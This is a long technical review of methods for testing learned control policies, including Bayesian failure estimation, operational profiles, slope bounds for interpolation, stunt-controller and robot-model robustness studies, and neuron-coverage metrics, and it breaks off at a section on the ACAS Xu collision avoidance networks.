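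where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted margin of 3 degrees with an uncertainty of 2 means a failure probability of about 7%.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that needs only pass-or-fail results. In each round, the method picks one test where its model of the failures is uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region and one inside a predicted failure region. Moss and colleagues applied it to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance in a flight simulator. Of 999 runs, 571 failed, whereas random testing would have produced about six failures. Weighting the model's predictions by the profile gave a failure probability of 0.58%. They stress that this figure depends heavily on the profile they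 assumed.

Another test used an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer. With 90 runs, the full method's estimate was off by 3.6%. A version that tested only the predicted edges was off by 94%, because without exploration it tends to concentrate on one failure region.

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use a Gaussian process to label every point in a driving scenario as pass, fail or unknown. They tested it on ten scenarios with five parameters each, running 1,000 simulations per scenario and requiring 70% confidence to label a point pass or fail. The method labelled 94.3% of the space but correctly identified only 58.9% of the failing part, compared with 25.0% for a grid. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers interpolated their reference answers from a finer grid, which could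 also miss narrow failures.

Both methods depend on smoothness, which Tu and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a tester scales mass to run from 0 to 1, tests it at steps of 0.1, and measures a margin of 3 degrees every time. The tester then fits a Gaussian process whose prior for the margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, with a correlation that decays exponentially with distance and is 0.90 between neighbouring tests. Halfway between two tests, it predicts a margin of about 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.1 degrees, which gives a failure probability of about 0.4%. The prediction would be the same if the policy failed at every mass between 0.84 and 0.87, because no test falls in that range. Estimating the correlation from the data would not help, since every measured margin is the same.

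Littlewood and Strigini rejected continuity assumptions for conventional software because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from an excess of some identifiable stress. Such assumptions are more plausible for a control policy whose margin depends on mass or speed, but the evaluator needs evidence for them beyond the model's own confidence.

### When the operational profile changes

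Suppose a driving policy fails once in 10 million trips on dry roads and once in 10,000 on ice. In a city where 0.1% of trips meet ice, the overall rate is

0.999 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 2 in 10 million.

Three million test trips there would more likely than not all pass. That result would support a limit of one failure in a million trips, which is correct for that location. If the company then deploys the same policy in a city where 5% of trips encounter ice, the failure rate rises to 5.1 in a million, about five times the limit.

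The old tests still support a weaker limit. Ice is 50 times as common in the new city, and no other condition has increased in frequency by a larger factor, so the failure rate can be at most 50 times as high. The limit becomes one in 20,000, provided that icy trips are alike in the two cities. If the old tests had included no ice, they would support no useful limit.

Profiles also change within one place, for example when roadworks begin. Driverless fleets may already show differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, though differences in reporting or chance could also explain it.

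Drawing a random sample from the profile is difficult even when the profile stays constant. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers of image test sets usually decide how many pictures of each kind they want and then collect whichever ones are convenient. The usual error bounds don't apply to such a sample, however large it is. Collecting every X-ray taken at a hospital in a year comes closer to a random sample, but only for that hospital.

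### Where each approach wastes tests

Testers can allocate tests badly whether they follow the profile or ignore likelihood. Suppose an envelope has 100 bins and two testers can each run 10,000 tests. One draws tests from the profile, and the other runs 100 in every bin. The policy fails in 1% of runs in one bin and never fails elsewhere.

| Failing bin's share of service | Failures per million runs in service | Chance of missing the fault, tests from the profile | Chance of missing the fault, 100 tests per bin |
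|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1 in 500 million | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99% | 37% |

Zhao and colleagues derive the break-even point between testing every bin equally and testing from the profile. Equal testing is better if the failing bin's share of service is well below one divided by the number of bins, here 1%, and worse if it is well above.

Supporters of the statistical view accept that their tests will usually miss the fault in the rare bin, since it causes so few failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third. A tester who ignores how likely each fault is to cause a failure can use the whole budget finding and fixing such faults while barely improving safety.

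This argument is weaker for systems with very strict targets. If each run lasts an hour, one failure per million runs is 1,000 times the failure rate allowed for a key aircraft component. Counting failures also treats a hard landing and a crash alike unless the evaluator weights them by severity. EASA's demand that test data be complete as well as representative makes sense for systems with such strict targets, because a condition too rare to appear in a random sample can still account for most of the permitted risk.

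## Whether a pass at one point holds at the points around it

If a policy passes its tests at aircraft masses of 10 and 11 tonnes, most engineers would expect it to pass at 10.5. Supporters of coverage rely on that expectation whenever they treat a tested bin as safe. Proofs, searches and the zero-failure bound depend on it less, but the value of a grid depends on how quickly the safety margin can change between operating points.

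### How far a margin reaches

Suppose an evaluator knows a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖ for all operating points x and y in the envelope.

Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between operating points, which makes L a Lipschitz constant. If a test passes with margin m, the margin at distance d from it is at least m − Ld, so the policy also passes everywhere within distance m/L. A set of tests shows that the policy passes throughout the envelope if the balls of radius m/L around the tested points cover it, where m is each test's own margin. If a test's margin isn't recorded, its result shows only that the policy passes at the tested point.

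Take five parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that every test has a margin of at least 0.2. The evaluator cuts each axis into k equal parts and puts one test at the centre of each cell. The points farthest from any test are the corners of the cells, at a distance of √5/(2k), so the tests clear everything if

√5/(2k) ≤ 0.2/L, which means k ≥ 5.59 × L.

| Slope bound L | Radius each test clears | Cells per axis | Tests needed |
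|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 112 | about 17.6 billion |

If the margin can change ten times as fast, about 70,000 times as many tests are needed. The 100,000-test grid with levels at the midpoints of ten intervals would be enough only if L were below about 1.8.

Knowing which parameter causes the steepness can greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose the margin can change by 20 across the range of one parameter but by only 0.5 across each of the other four. The evaluator can then use 175 cells along the steep parameter and seven along each of the others, which takes 420,175 tests instead of 17.6 billion.

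The method also needs fewer tests when a policy passes by a wide margin. A test with a margin of 0.05 clears only a quarter of the radius, so the evaluator has to add more tests around it. The margin approaches zero near the edge of a failure region, so no finite number of tests clears every safe point.

Some researchers use the same reasoning to train policies. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses linear approximations of the physics and the reward around one training condition to estimate data for nearby conditions. Its experiments use environments in which the physics and the reward change smoothly with the parameters, so the method relies on much the same assumption as the evaluator does.

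### Why the slope is hard to bound

Test results cannot determine L, because the steepest slope between any two tests is only a lower bound on it. In the earlier example of a policy that fails only at masses between 0.84 and 0.87 of the range, every measured margin was the same, so the measured slope was zero.

An upper bound has to come from analysis, and for a closed loop it is often far too high. The two-ReLU policy from the earlier proof example computes u = −0.4x, so the true size of its slope is 0.4. A standard bound multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices, which here gives √2 × 0.566 = 0.8. That is twice the true value, and the excess compounds at every step of the closed loop, as it does with plain intervals. An evaluator who relied on this bound would run far more tests than necessary.

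In many systems the margin can also jump, and then no finite L exists. There are three common causes:

- **Switching.** A controller might start to steer only once the car reaches 10 m/s in reverse. On a slightly more slippery road the car might reach only 9.9 m/s, so it never steers at all.
- **Contact.** A walking robot's foot can clear the edge of a step by a millimetre or catch on it.
- **Discrete actions.** A collision avoidance policy has to choose between advisories such as "climb" and "descend", and a difference of one foot in altitude can change its choice.

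The slope argument still works on each side of a jump if the evaluator knows where the jump is. In hand-written rules, the thresholds that cause jumps are visible, but in a network they depend on thousands of weights and are harder to see.

A jump in the correct action can cause failures even when the physics is smooth. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the state changes at the rate c₁a + c₂a², where a is the policy's action and c₁ and c₂ stay constant during a run. To bring a positive state back to zero with a small action, the policy needs a negative action when c₁ is positive and a positive one when c₁ is negative. A network could pass at c₁ = −1 and c₁ = 1 but switch the sign of its action at 0.1 instead of 0. It would then push the state the wrong way for every c₁ between 0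 and 0.1, which would be an interpolation failure.

### A stunt controller away from its development conditions

One experiment appears to show how little can be inferred from a pass at one point. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a learned controller called G-Maneuver on the J-turn, in which a car accelerates in reverse, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller produces a schedule in advance, with a fixed command for each of five phases and a condition for switching to the next. On dry asphalt, from a single starting condition, it had a reported success rate of 90.11%.

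The researchers ran it once at every point of a six-dimensional grid in the driving simulator CARLA, 1,152 trials in all.

| Dimension | Levels | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog, rain | Road friction (0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6) |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | How settled the car is at the start |
| Reverse speed at which steering begins | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | The controller's own schedule |
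| Heading change at which counter-steering begins | 75°, 90°, 105° | The controller's own schedule |
| Time of day | Day, night | Lighting only |
| Time simulated afterwards | 0, 5, 10 s | Nothing during the manoeuvre |

To pass, the car had to turn within 10 degrees of 180 and finish under control. Finishing under control meant that, for the last half second, the car rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and pointed within 15 degrees of its direction of travel. The car turned the required amount in 215 trials and passed in 195, or 16.9% of all trials. It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271.

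The two switching thresholds interacted. When steering began at 10 m/s, the controller passed 37.5% to 56.2% of trials at each of the three heading thresholds. When it began at 6 m/s, the controller passed 43.8% of trials with the 75-degree threshold and none with the other two. A tester who kept the heading threshold at 105 degrees and varied only the speed would wrongly conclude that 6 m/s never works.

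#### An adaptive search of the same grid

The researchers then checked how much of this an adaptive search would have found with fewer trials. The search starts at the corners of the grid. Wherever a pass and a fail lie on the same line, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them until it locates the change. It also tests the middle of the grid and every neighbour of each passing point. It stopped after 631 trials, 54.8% of the grid.

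By then the search had tested every level of every parameter, so a coverage metric that counts levels would give it 100%. It had found 181 of the 195 passing points, or 92.8% of the boundary between passes and failures. The 14 it missed formed two small, isolated passing regions, at 14 and 18 m/s with the 75-degree threshold. The search had tried 68 points at those settings, and all failed. Missing a passing region does no harm by itself, but the same search applied to a policy that usually passes could miss an isolated failure region in the same way.

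All 195 passing points lie on the boundary, meaning each has at least one failing neighbour one grid step away. But one step can add 4 m/s to the reverse speed or change clear weather to fog, so this is weak evidence about points that are close together.

#### How much of the drop is interpolation failure

Very little of the fall from 90.11% to 16.9% can be interpolation failure, because the developers tuned the controller at a single operating point and interpolation requires at least two. The trials elsewhere are useful for a different question, which is how far the controller's success extends beyond the tuned point.

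Two of the six dimensions are thresholds in the controller itself. Changing them changes the controller rather than the road, so a failure at one combination of thresholds is no evidence that the controller fails with another. Six of the 12 combinations failed all 96 of their trials, accounting for 576 of the 957 failures. The best combination passed 54 of its 96 trials.

The half-second wait caused more of the failures. No trial with this wait passed, most likely because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension after being placed on the road. A real car would rarely start in this state. Without those trials, the best combination passed 54 of 72, or 75%. Picking the best of 12 combinations afterwards favors the controller, but 75% is much closer to the reported 90.11% than 16.9% is.

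The effect of weather is also unclear. In fog, 4.9% of trials passed, compared with 22.6% in rain, even though the road was more slippery in rain. But the cars in the fog trials were already rolling at 0.49 m/s at the start, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of fog from that of the initial speed. Time of day and the time simulated afterwards made almost no difference, so the grid effectively contains 192 distinct conditions, each run six times.

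The study gives stronger evidence that the choice of requirement matters. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and measured the turn over the whole run, including the time after the controller had finished. The combination of 18 m/s and 105 degrees scored best, with 54.2% success. It never passed the stricter test, because the car typically turned about 158 degrees and reached 180 only by coasting. Using a margin calculated from the built-in score would have meant accepting a region around settings that fail the stricter test.

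The researchers also performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper at about 6 m/s. It turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the limit. But the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its peak roll was only about a tenth as large. Even with a sound value of L, a margin based on roll in this simulator would be of little use for judging a real car.

### Policies tested between their training conditions

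Experiments that test policies separately inside and outside the training range give a more direct answer. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) provided an early template for them. It varied two or three physical parameters, such as mass, length or friction, in six simulated control tasks. Policies trained with PPO succeeded in 78% of runs when training and testing both used one fixed setting, and in 71% when both used random settings from the same range. A third score, which combined three tests outside the training conditions, was 48%. For a one-legged hopping robot, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

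Packer and colleagues drew training settings at random from the whole range, leaving no deliberate gaps. The middle figure, which they call "interpolation", therefore does not measure performance in gaps between training values. The hopper's 40% could come from a policy that is mediocre at every setting, or from one that is excellent at some settings and very poor at others.

Benad and colleagues trained policies on 20 combinations of conditions in each of 14 simulated tasks, then tested them on 20 new combinations from the same ranges and 20 from outside them. The scores below are averages over all the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

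| Policy | Training conditions | New conditions inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the conditions from recent experience and adjusts some of its weights | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Receives the conditions as extra inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Trained on varied conditions without being told which apply | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

All three do as well on new conditions inside the range as on the ones they trained on, and clearly worse outside it. This is the best evidence here for trusting interpolation. The match inside the range holds even for the task in which the correct action reverses at c₁ = 0. On that task, the policy that received the conditions scored 180 out of 200 in training and 181 on new conditions inside the range.

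Averages like these can still hide a narrow failure. In that task c₁ ran from −5 to 5, so a network that reversed its action at 0.1 instead of 0 would fail in only 1% of the range. Twenty randomly drawn conditions have an 82% chance of missing a band that narrow. The experiment therefore rules out a general decline between training conditions, but not the kind of isolated failure that matters for a safety claim.

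Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, came closer to finding a failure between training values. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a 2 kg payload placed 0.6 metres behind the centre, at the centre, or 0.6 metres in front, then tested it between and beyond those positions. A policy that could observe the payload's position scored 31, while one trained in the same way without this information scored 92. Mráz and Biedenkapp suspect that the first policy overfitted to the three training positions. However, the score combines tests inside and outside the training range, so the losses might lie mainly outside it and not be interpolation failures.

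Their results for balancing a pole on a cart suggest that this is possible. Training used seven pole lengths from 0.35 to 0.75 metres, and all four test lengths inside that range fell between training values. At those four lengths, policies trained at fixed lengths did nearly as well as policies whose pole length changed during each training run. The fixed-length policies fell furthest behind on poles longer than any they had trained on.

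### Robot models under small changes

Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many models now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models after changing one of seven conditions, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates for three of the models.

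| Model | Original tasks | Changed camera | Changed starting pose | Changed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% |

Some of the changes were small, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, while others doubled its distance from the scene, so the averages don't show how close to the original view the failures begin. Moving the target object also hurt performance badly, but adding other objects to the table had little effect on several models. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually was.

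Fei and colleagues also found that pairs of changes consistently reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by more than they would if their effects were independent. For instance, if a new camera view alone left 60% of the original success rate and a new starting pose alone left 40%, independent effects would leave 24% with both changes. Passing with each change separately is therefore poor evidence of passing with both.

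These failures are serious, but most are not interpolation failures, where a model fails at a point between two points at which it passes. The models were trained on a fixed camera view, so a new view lies outside their training data, not between two views at which they had passed. The pairs of nearly identical scenes in WorldFailBench are closer to the problem, but a pass in one scene and a failure in the other show only a boundary between passing and failing, because there is no second pass on the far side of the failure.

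*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests several strengths of each change, so it could reveal a policy that fails at one strength but passes at weaker and stronger ones. For NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 model, success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved farther. With stronger changes in brightness, it went from 62% to 66.5% to 61%, and with more distracting objects it rose from 72% to 81.5%. The rates come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 runs each, so a difference of four or five points could easily be chance. The rise with distracting objects is larger, but it is one of the most extreme results among many comparisons, so it could also be chance. For now, the reversals are a reason not to assume that a policy that passes under a strong change will also pass under a weak one.

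### What broader training data can fix

The natural remedy, training on more varied conditions, often works. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes and used them to retrain a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall success rate on the 10,030 altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed camera views, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

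Later models have improved without relying only on extra data. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0% for changed starting poses with a model that expresses its movements relative to what it observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. This model scores 69.7% for changed camera views, well below the retrained model's 92.8%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% over all the altered tasks for a model with no additional training on them, against 96.75% on the original tasks. The weaknesses of 2025 are now smaller, but a score on the original tasks still overstates how well a model copes with variations.

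Broader training also helps policies for simpler machines. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced an upright pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test runs, a policy trained with fixed values earned an average reward of 440, and one trained with varied values earned 643. But the second policy's rewards had a standard deviation of 232, so many of its runs probably scored below 440, and varied training did not make every condition safe.

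Policies trained at a single setting can fail on real machines even when they pass in simulation. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) found that policies trained without 10% variations in the physical parameters could not swing a real pendulum close to upright. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without variation survived 95% of its simulated runs, about as many as the policies trained with it. With such policies, the real bicycle vibrated strongly and fell over at once. The real machine may have differed from the simulation in ways nobody had listed, but training over a range of conditions made the policies less sensitive to the difference.

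Training on a wider range can also make a policy worse. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three training ranges for a humanoid robot. The average error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.27 m/s with the wide one and 0.20 m/s with one chosen to balance robustness against accuracy. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), policies trained over very different conditions can become too cautious even in normal conditions.

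Training on more values within the same range does not always make a policy more reliable. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained pole-balancing policies on between 1 and 61 pole lengths, keeping the total amount of training the same. The conventional policies did best with about three lengths and clearly worse with 61, probably because they had too little practice at each length. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a policy trained under many conditions is reliable between them.

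The same robotics text recommends testing at settings held out from training. Within the range, the most informative settings are those farthest from any training value. If training used the five-parameter grid with ten levels, these would be the centres of its 59,049 cells. The ball-shaped failure region that all 100,000 grid tests missed was centred on one of them, so testing the centres would have exposed it with 59% more runs. The evaluator should report the worst of these results as well as the average, and add tests wherever neighbouring results differ sharply.

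## Whether a high coverage score means few undiscovered failures

In the J-turn trials, the adaptive search tested every level of every parameter and still missed two small regions. Full coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that every failure has been found, but a high score could still be a useful sign that few remain. Researchers have most often tested this idea with coverage measured inside the network, counting the neurons that tests activate rather than the operating conditions they cover.

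### Neuron coverage and its successors

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* dates the first such metric, neuron coverage, to 2017. Its inventors compared neurons to the statements of an ordinary program, each of which a thorough tester would want to execute at least once. For a chosen threshold, often 0.5,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons).

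A small network in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) can illustrate how little this requires. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers of three ReLU units each. The first layer computes 4a + b, −2b and b − a, then sets negative results to zero to give h₁, h₂ and h₃. The second layer computes 2h₁ − 7h₂ + h₃, 3h₁ + 6h₂ − 5h₃ and −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃, and also sets negative results to zero.

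| Test (a, b) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 |

Each of the six neurons exceeds 0.5 in at least one of the two tests, so the tests together achieve 100% neuron coverage. But a is zero in both tests, so if a were the crosswind, the network would have full coverage without being tested in a crosswind.

K-multisection coverage is harder to satisfy. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, cuts that range into k equal sections, and computes

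k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches) ÷ (k × number of neurons).

A test can reach at most one section per neuron, so m tests can cover at most m/k of all sections. With k = 1,000, the two tests above score at most 0.2%. The metric still counts each neuron separately, so it doesn't measure which combinations of sections the tests reach.

Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter standard from avionics guidance for the most critical conventional software. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", MC/DC requires evidence that changing any one of the three conditions alone can change the outcome. Four tests are enough, while covering every combination would take eight.

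In the neural version, called sign-sign coverage, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two tests cover the pair if both neurons switch on or off between the tests and no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches. The small network has nine such pairs between its hidden layers. The two tests in the table cover none of them, because all three first-layer neurons switch. Adding a test at (1, −0.1) covers two pairs, because between it and (0, −1) only the first neuron in the first layer switches, and the first and third neurons in the second layer also switch.

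### The correlation studies of 2019 to 2022

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers. They attacked each one with three methods that alter images slightly to cause errors, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 models in total. They measured robustness by estimating the smallest change to an image that could alter a model's answer, and compared this with coverage. Models with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Robustness also did not improve more when the altered images added more coverage.

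However, all the models for each dataset were tested on the same images, so the differences in coverage came from the models. The result is a good reason not to rank models by coverage, but it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures in a single model.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, varied the test sets instead. They first identified a flaw in earlier experiments, which had added adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) to a test set and observed that coverage rose. For one classifier, adding 5,000 adversarial images to 5,000 ordinary ones raised k-multisection coverage from 58.5% to 63.8%. Adding 5,000 ordinary images in their place raised it to 64.5%, so the larger test set could explain the whole increase.

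To remove this effect, Chen and colleagues paired nine models with suitable attacks. For each of the 29 pairs, they drew 500 test sets of equal size, each with a random share of adversarial images. K-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 with that share in only one pair, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that they tried it on only one classifier and one attack, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to score lower.

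In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) used four image datasets to replicate and extend a study by Yan and colleagues. They altered training images at random, kept those that a model misclassified, and split these by whether they raised coverage. Retraining on either group gave models of similar quality, with no significant difference on any of 11 measures. This is evidence against using coverage to choose training examples. It is weaker evidence about testing, because both groups contained only failures that the researchers had already found.

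### What these studies leave open

Chen and colleagues counted how many inputs in a test set were adversarial or misclassified, without checking whether several errors had the same cause. This matters because coverage is supposed to spread tests out. Suppose one set of 100 tests lies entirely inside a single failure region, while another is spread over the envelope and hits three failure regions once each. The first set has a failure rate of 100% and the second 3%, so the set with better coverage looks worse by this measure even though it reveals more separate problems.

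They also drew test sets that contained only ordinary images. In 45 of 61 comparisons, coverage had no significant correlation with the share of errors, and the correlation never reached 0.4. But the share of errors barely differs between random test sets of equal size, so coverage had little variation to predict. A classifier with 98.7% accuracy makes about 13 errors per 1,000 images, give or take four.

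Most of the models were image classifiers, which don't control a physical system. Two of Chen and colleagues' models, Dave and Chauffeur, are closer to control policies because they predict a steering angle from camera images. The researchers altered the images by blocking patches of the view or changing the light. The table gives the correlation between each of three metrics and the share of altered images. Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that exceed their highest output on the training data.

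| Model and alteration | Neuron coverage | K-multisection coverage | Strong activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave, blocked patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Dave, changed light | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| Chauffeur, blocked patches | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 |
| Chauffeur, changed light | −0.06 | −0.99 | 0.16 |

For Dave, strong activation coverage rises with the share of blocked images and falls with the share of images in changed light, so an evaluator who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell whether a high score is a good sign. Even these two models ran on recorded images, so their steering errors never affected the next image.

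### Better metrics, and coverage as a guide

Supporters of coverage reply that these results discredit only crude metrics. One objection to neuron coverage is that it ignores how neurons act together. NeuraL Coverage, a layer-wise metric from 2023, addresses this by measuring how much each neuron's output varies over the tests and how the outputs in a layer vary together. But the score has no upper limit, so a regulator could not require 100%.

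Surprise coverage is based on how unusual the network's internal outputs are for each test, compared with those on the training data. The tester divides the range of these surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one version of surprise coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the share of adversarial images for five of the nine models. For the two steering models, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.99, far higher than for the metrics in the table.

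The correlation depends heavily on the upper limit of the range of surprise values. For one classifier, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.71 when the range included every surprise value, but fell to between −0.83 and −0.86 when Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth. A likely reason is that many adversarial images were then above the limit and no longer counted. There is a case for a limit, since an image of an apple has a very high surprise value for a network that reads traffic signs but is no use as a test. However, nobody has a rule for where to set the limit.

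*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) discards unrealistic inputs, then counts three-way combinations of features that a second network has learned. The calculation does not use the tested network's neurons.

They report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between this score and the number of failures in a test set, but each test set contained all the images of the previous one plus some new ones. Coverage and the number of failures could therefore only rise, and the number of tests would have correlated with failures just as well. Chen and colleagues had identified the same problem with test-set size three years earlier.

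Another of their experiments used simple images of shapes that differ in size, position and rotation to separate the effect of variety from that of the number of images. In one comparison, adding about 12,300 images with a new shape size raised coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while adding 221,212 images with sizes already in the set raised it only to 63.2%. Across all the features, adding new variety raised coverage more than adding a much larger number of similar images in 585 of 750 comparisons. So the metric does measure variety, but this experiment did not count failures.

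Another reply is that coverage is more useful for generating tests than for grading them, as in the search for unsafe pulses in visual prostheses. Yang and colleagues found that a coverage-guided search caused significantly fewer misclassifications than attacks that use the network's gradients to look for errors directly. However, retraining a model against one method did not fix the failures found by the other. The two methods therefore seem to find different failures, which is a reason to use both.

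It is unclear how much coverage guidance helps a search find failures, because a search that altered images in the same way but ignored coverage might find the same ones. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists 36 studies that counted the failures found by generated tests, but only eight that measured the effect of coverage guidance. It also reports that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate coverage metrics.

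*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that makes it easier to run several metrics on the same tests. It computes neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, surprise measures and input distribution coverage through one interface. It also computes mutation scores, which measure how many deliberately altered copies of a model the tests can tell apart from the original. Kao and colleagues describe how the program works but don't test whether any of its scores predict failures.

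### Coverage of states and actions

Testers can also measure coverage of the states that a policy visits in closed loop. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes several such metrics, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. One divides the range of each state variable into sections and counts the sections that the tests visit. Another, state-action coverage, is the share of all possible state-action pairs that occur in the tests.

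Shi and colleagues found that higher coverage went with lower reward, which would be expected if failures themselves raise coverage. Suppose a policy balances a pole, a run ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, and the tester divides the range from −15 to 15 degrees into 30 one-degree sections. A good policy that never lets the pole tilt more than 2 degrees visits four sections, a coverage of 13%, while a bad policy that drops the pole in both directions visits all 30. To get full coverage from the good policy, the tester would have to start some runs with the pole already tilted, and some of those starts might be impossible to recover from.

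Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage during training. He compressed the visited states into a two-dimensional map, laid a grid over it and computed the share of occupied cells. He then chose starting states partly to fill gaps in coverage. Over 50 training runs of a pole-balancing task, this raised coverage by 19.5% and reward by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes.

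The gain in reward can't be credited to coverage alone, because the method also restarted training near the starting states that had scored best. The coverage score may also miss a large region that the policy never enters, because the grid extends only as far as the states on the map. Kusari did not check whether higher coverage went with fewer failures in later, independent tests, and a correlation with reward during the same runs does not show that it did.

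### An experiment that would settle the question

If a policy passes every test in a set, any failures it has remain undiscovered, whatever the set's coverage. A high coverage score can be reassuring only if a test set with that score would probably have caught a failure if the policy had one. An experiment to check this therefore needs many policies, some with known failure regions and some with none.

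Researchers could start with pole balancing, which takes little compute. They could train a few hundred policies separately, so that they fail under different combinations of pole length, cart mass and friction. To map the failures, they would run each policy at 100,000 random operating points and group neighbouring failures into regions. A region that fills 0.1% of the envelope would produce about 100 failures, enough to find it reliably if it is compact. The researchers would keep these runs separate from the tests under study.

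The researchers would then prepare test sets of 1,000 runs each, some clustered, some random and some spread out as evenly as possible. They would have to choose the operating points before seeing any results, so that they couldn't favour runs in which the policy was already failing. For each set they would record neuron coverage, state coverage, the covering radius and the failure regions it hit. Counting regions instead of failing runs would avoid penalising sets whose tests were spread out.

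A random set of 1,000 tests misses a failure region that fills 0.1% of the envelope 37% of the time. If sets with high coverage missed such regions only 25% of the time, a study of about 230 policies, each with one such region, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Mapping the policies' failures would take 23 million runs, not many more than the 20 million that Uesato and colleagues ran for their humanoid.

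The researchers would then look only at test sets in which every run passed, because the evaluator's question is about those sets and because failing runs can inflate state coverage. If coverage is informative, policies that passed a high-scoring set should fail less often in the independent runs than policies that passed a low-scoring set of the same size. Neuron coverage would also have to predict those failures better than the covering radius does, because an evaluator can compute the covering radius without access to the network's weights.

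## What simulation missed and exhaustive analysis found in a collision avoidance system

An evaluator can only tell which failures a set of tests missed if another method finds them. Researchers have made this comparison for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, by both simulating millions of encounters and analysing whole ranges of speed, heading and position.

### How the 45 networks steer an aircraft

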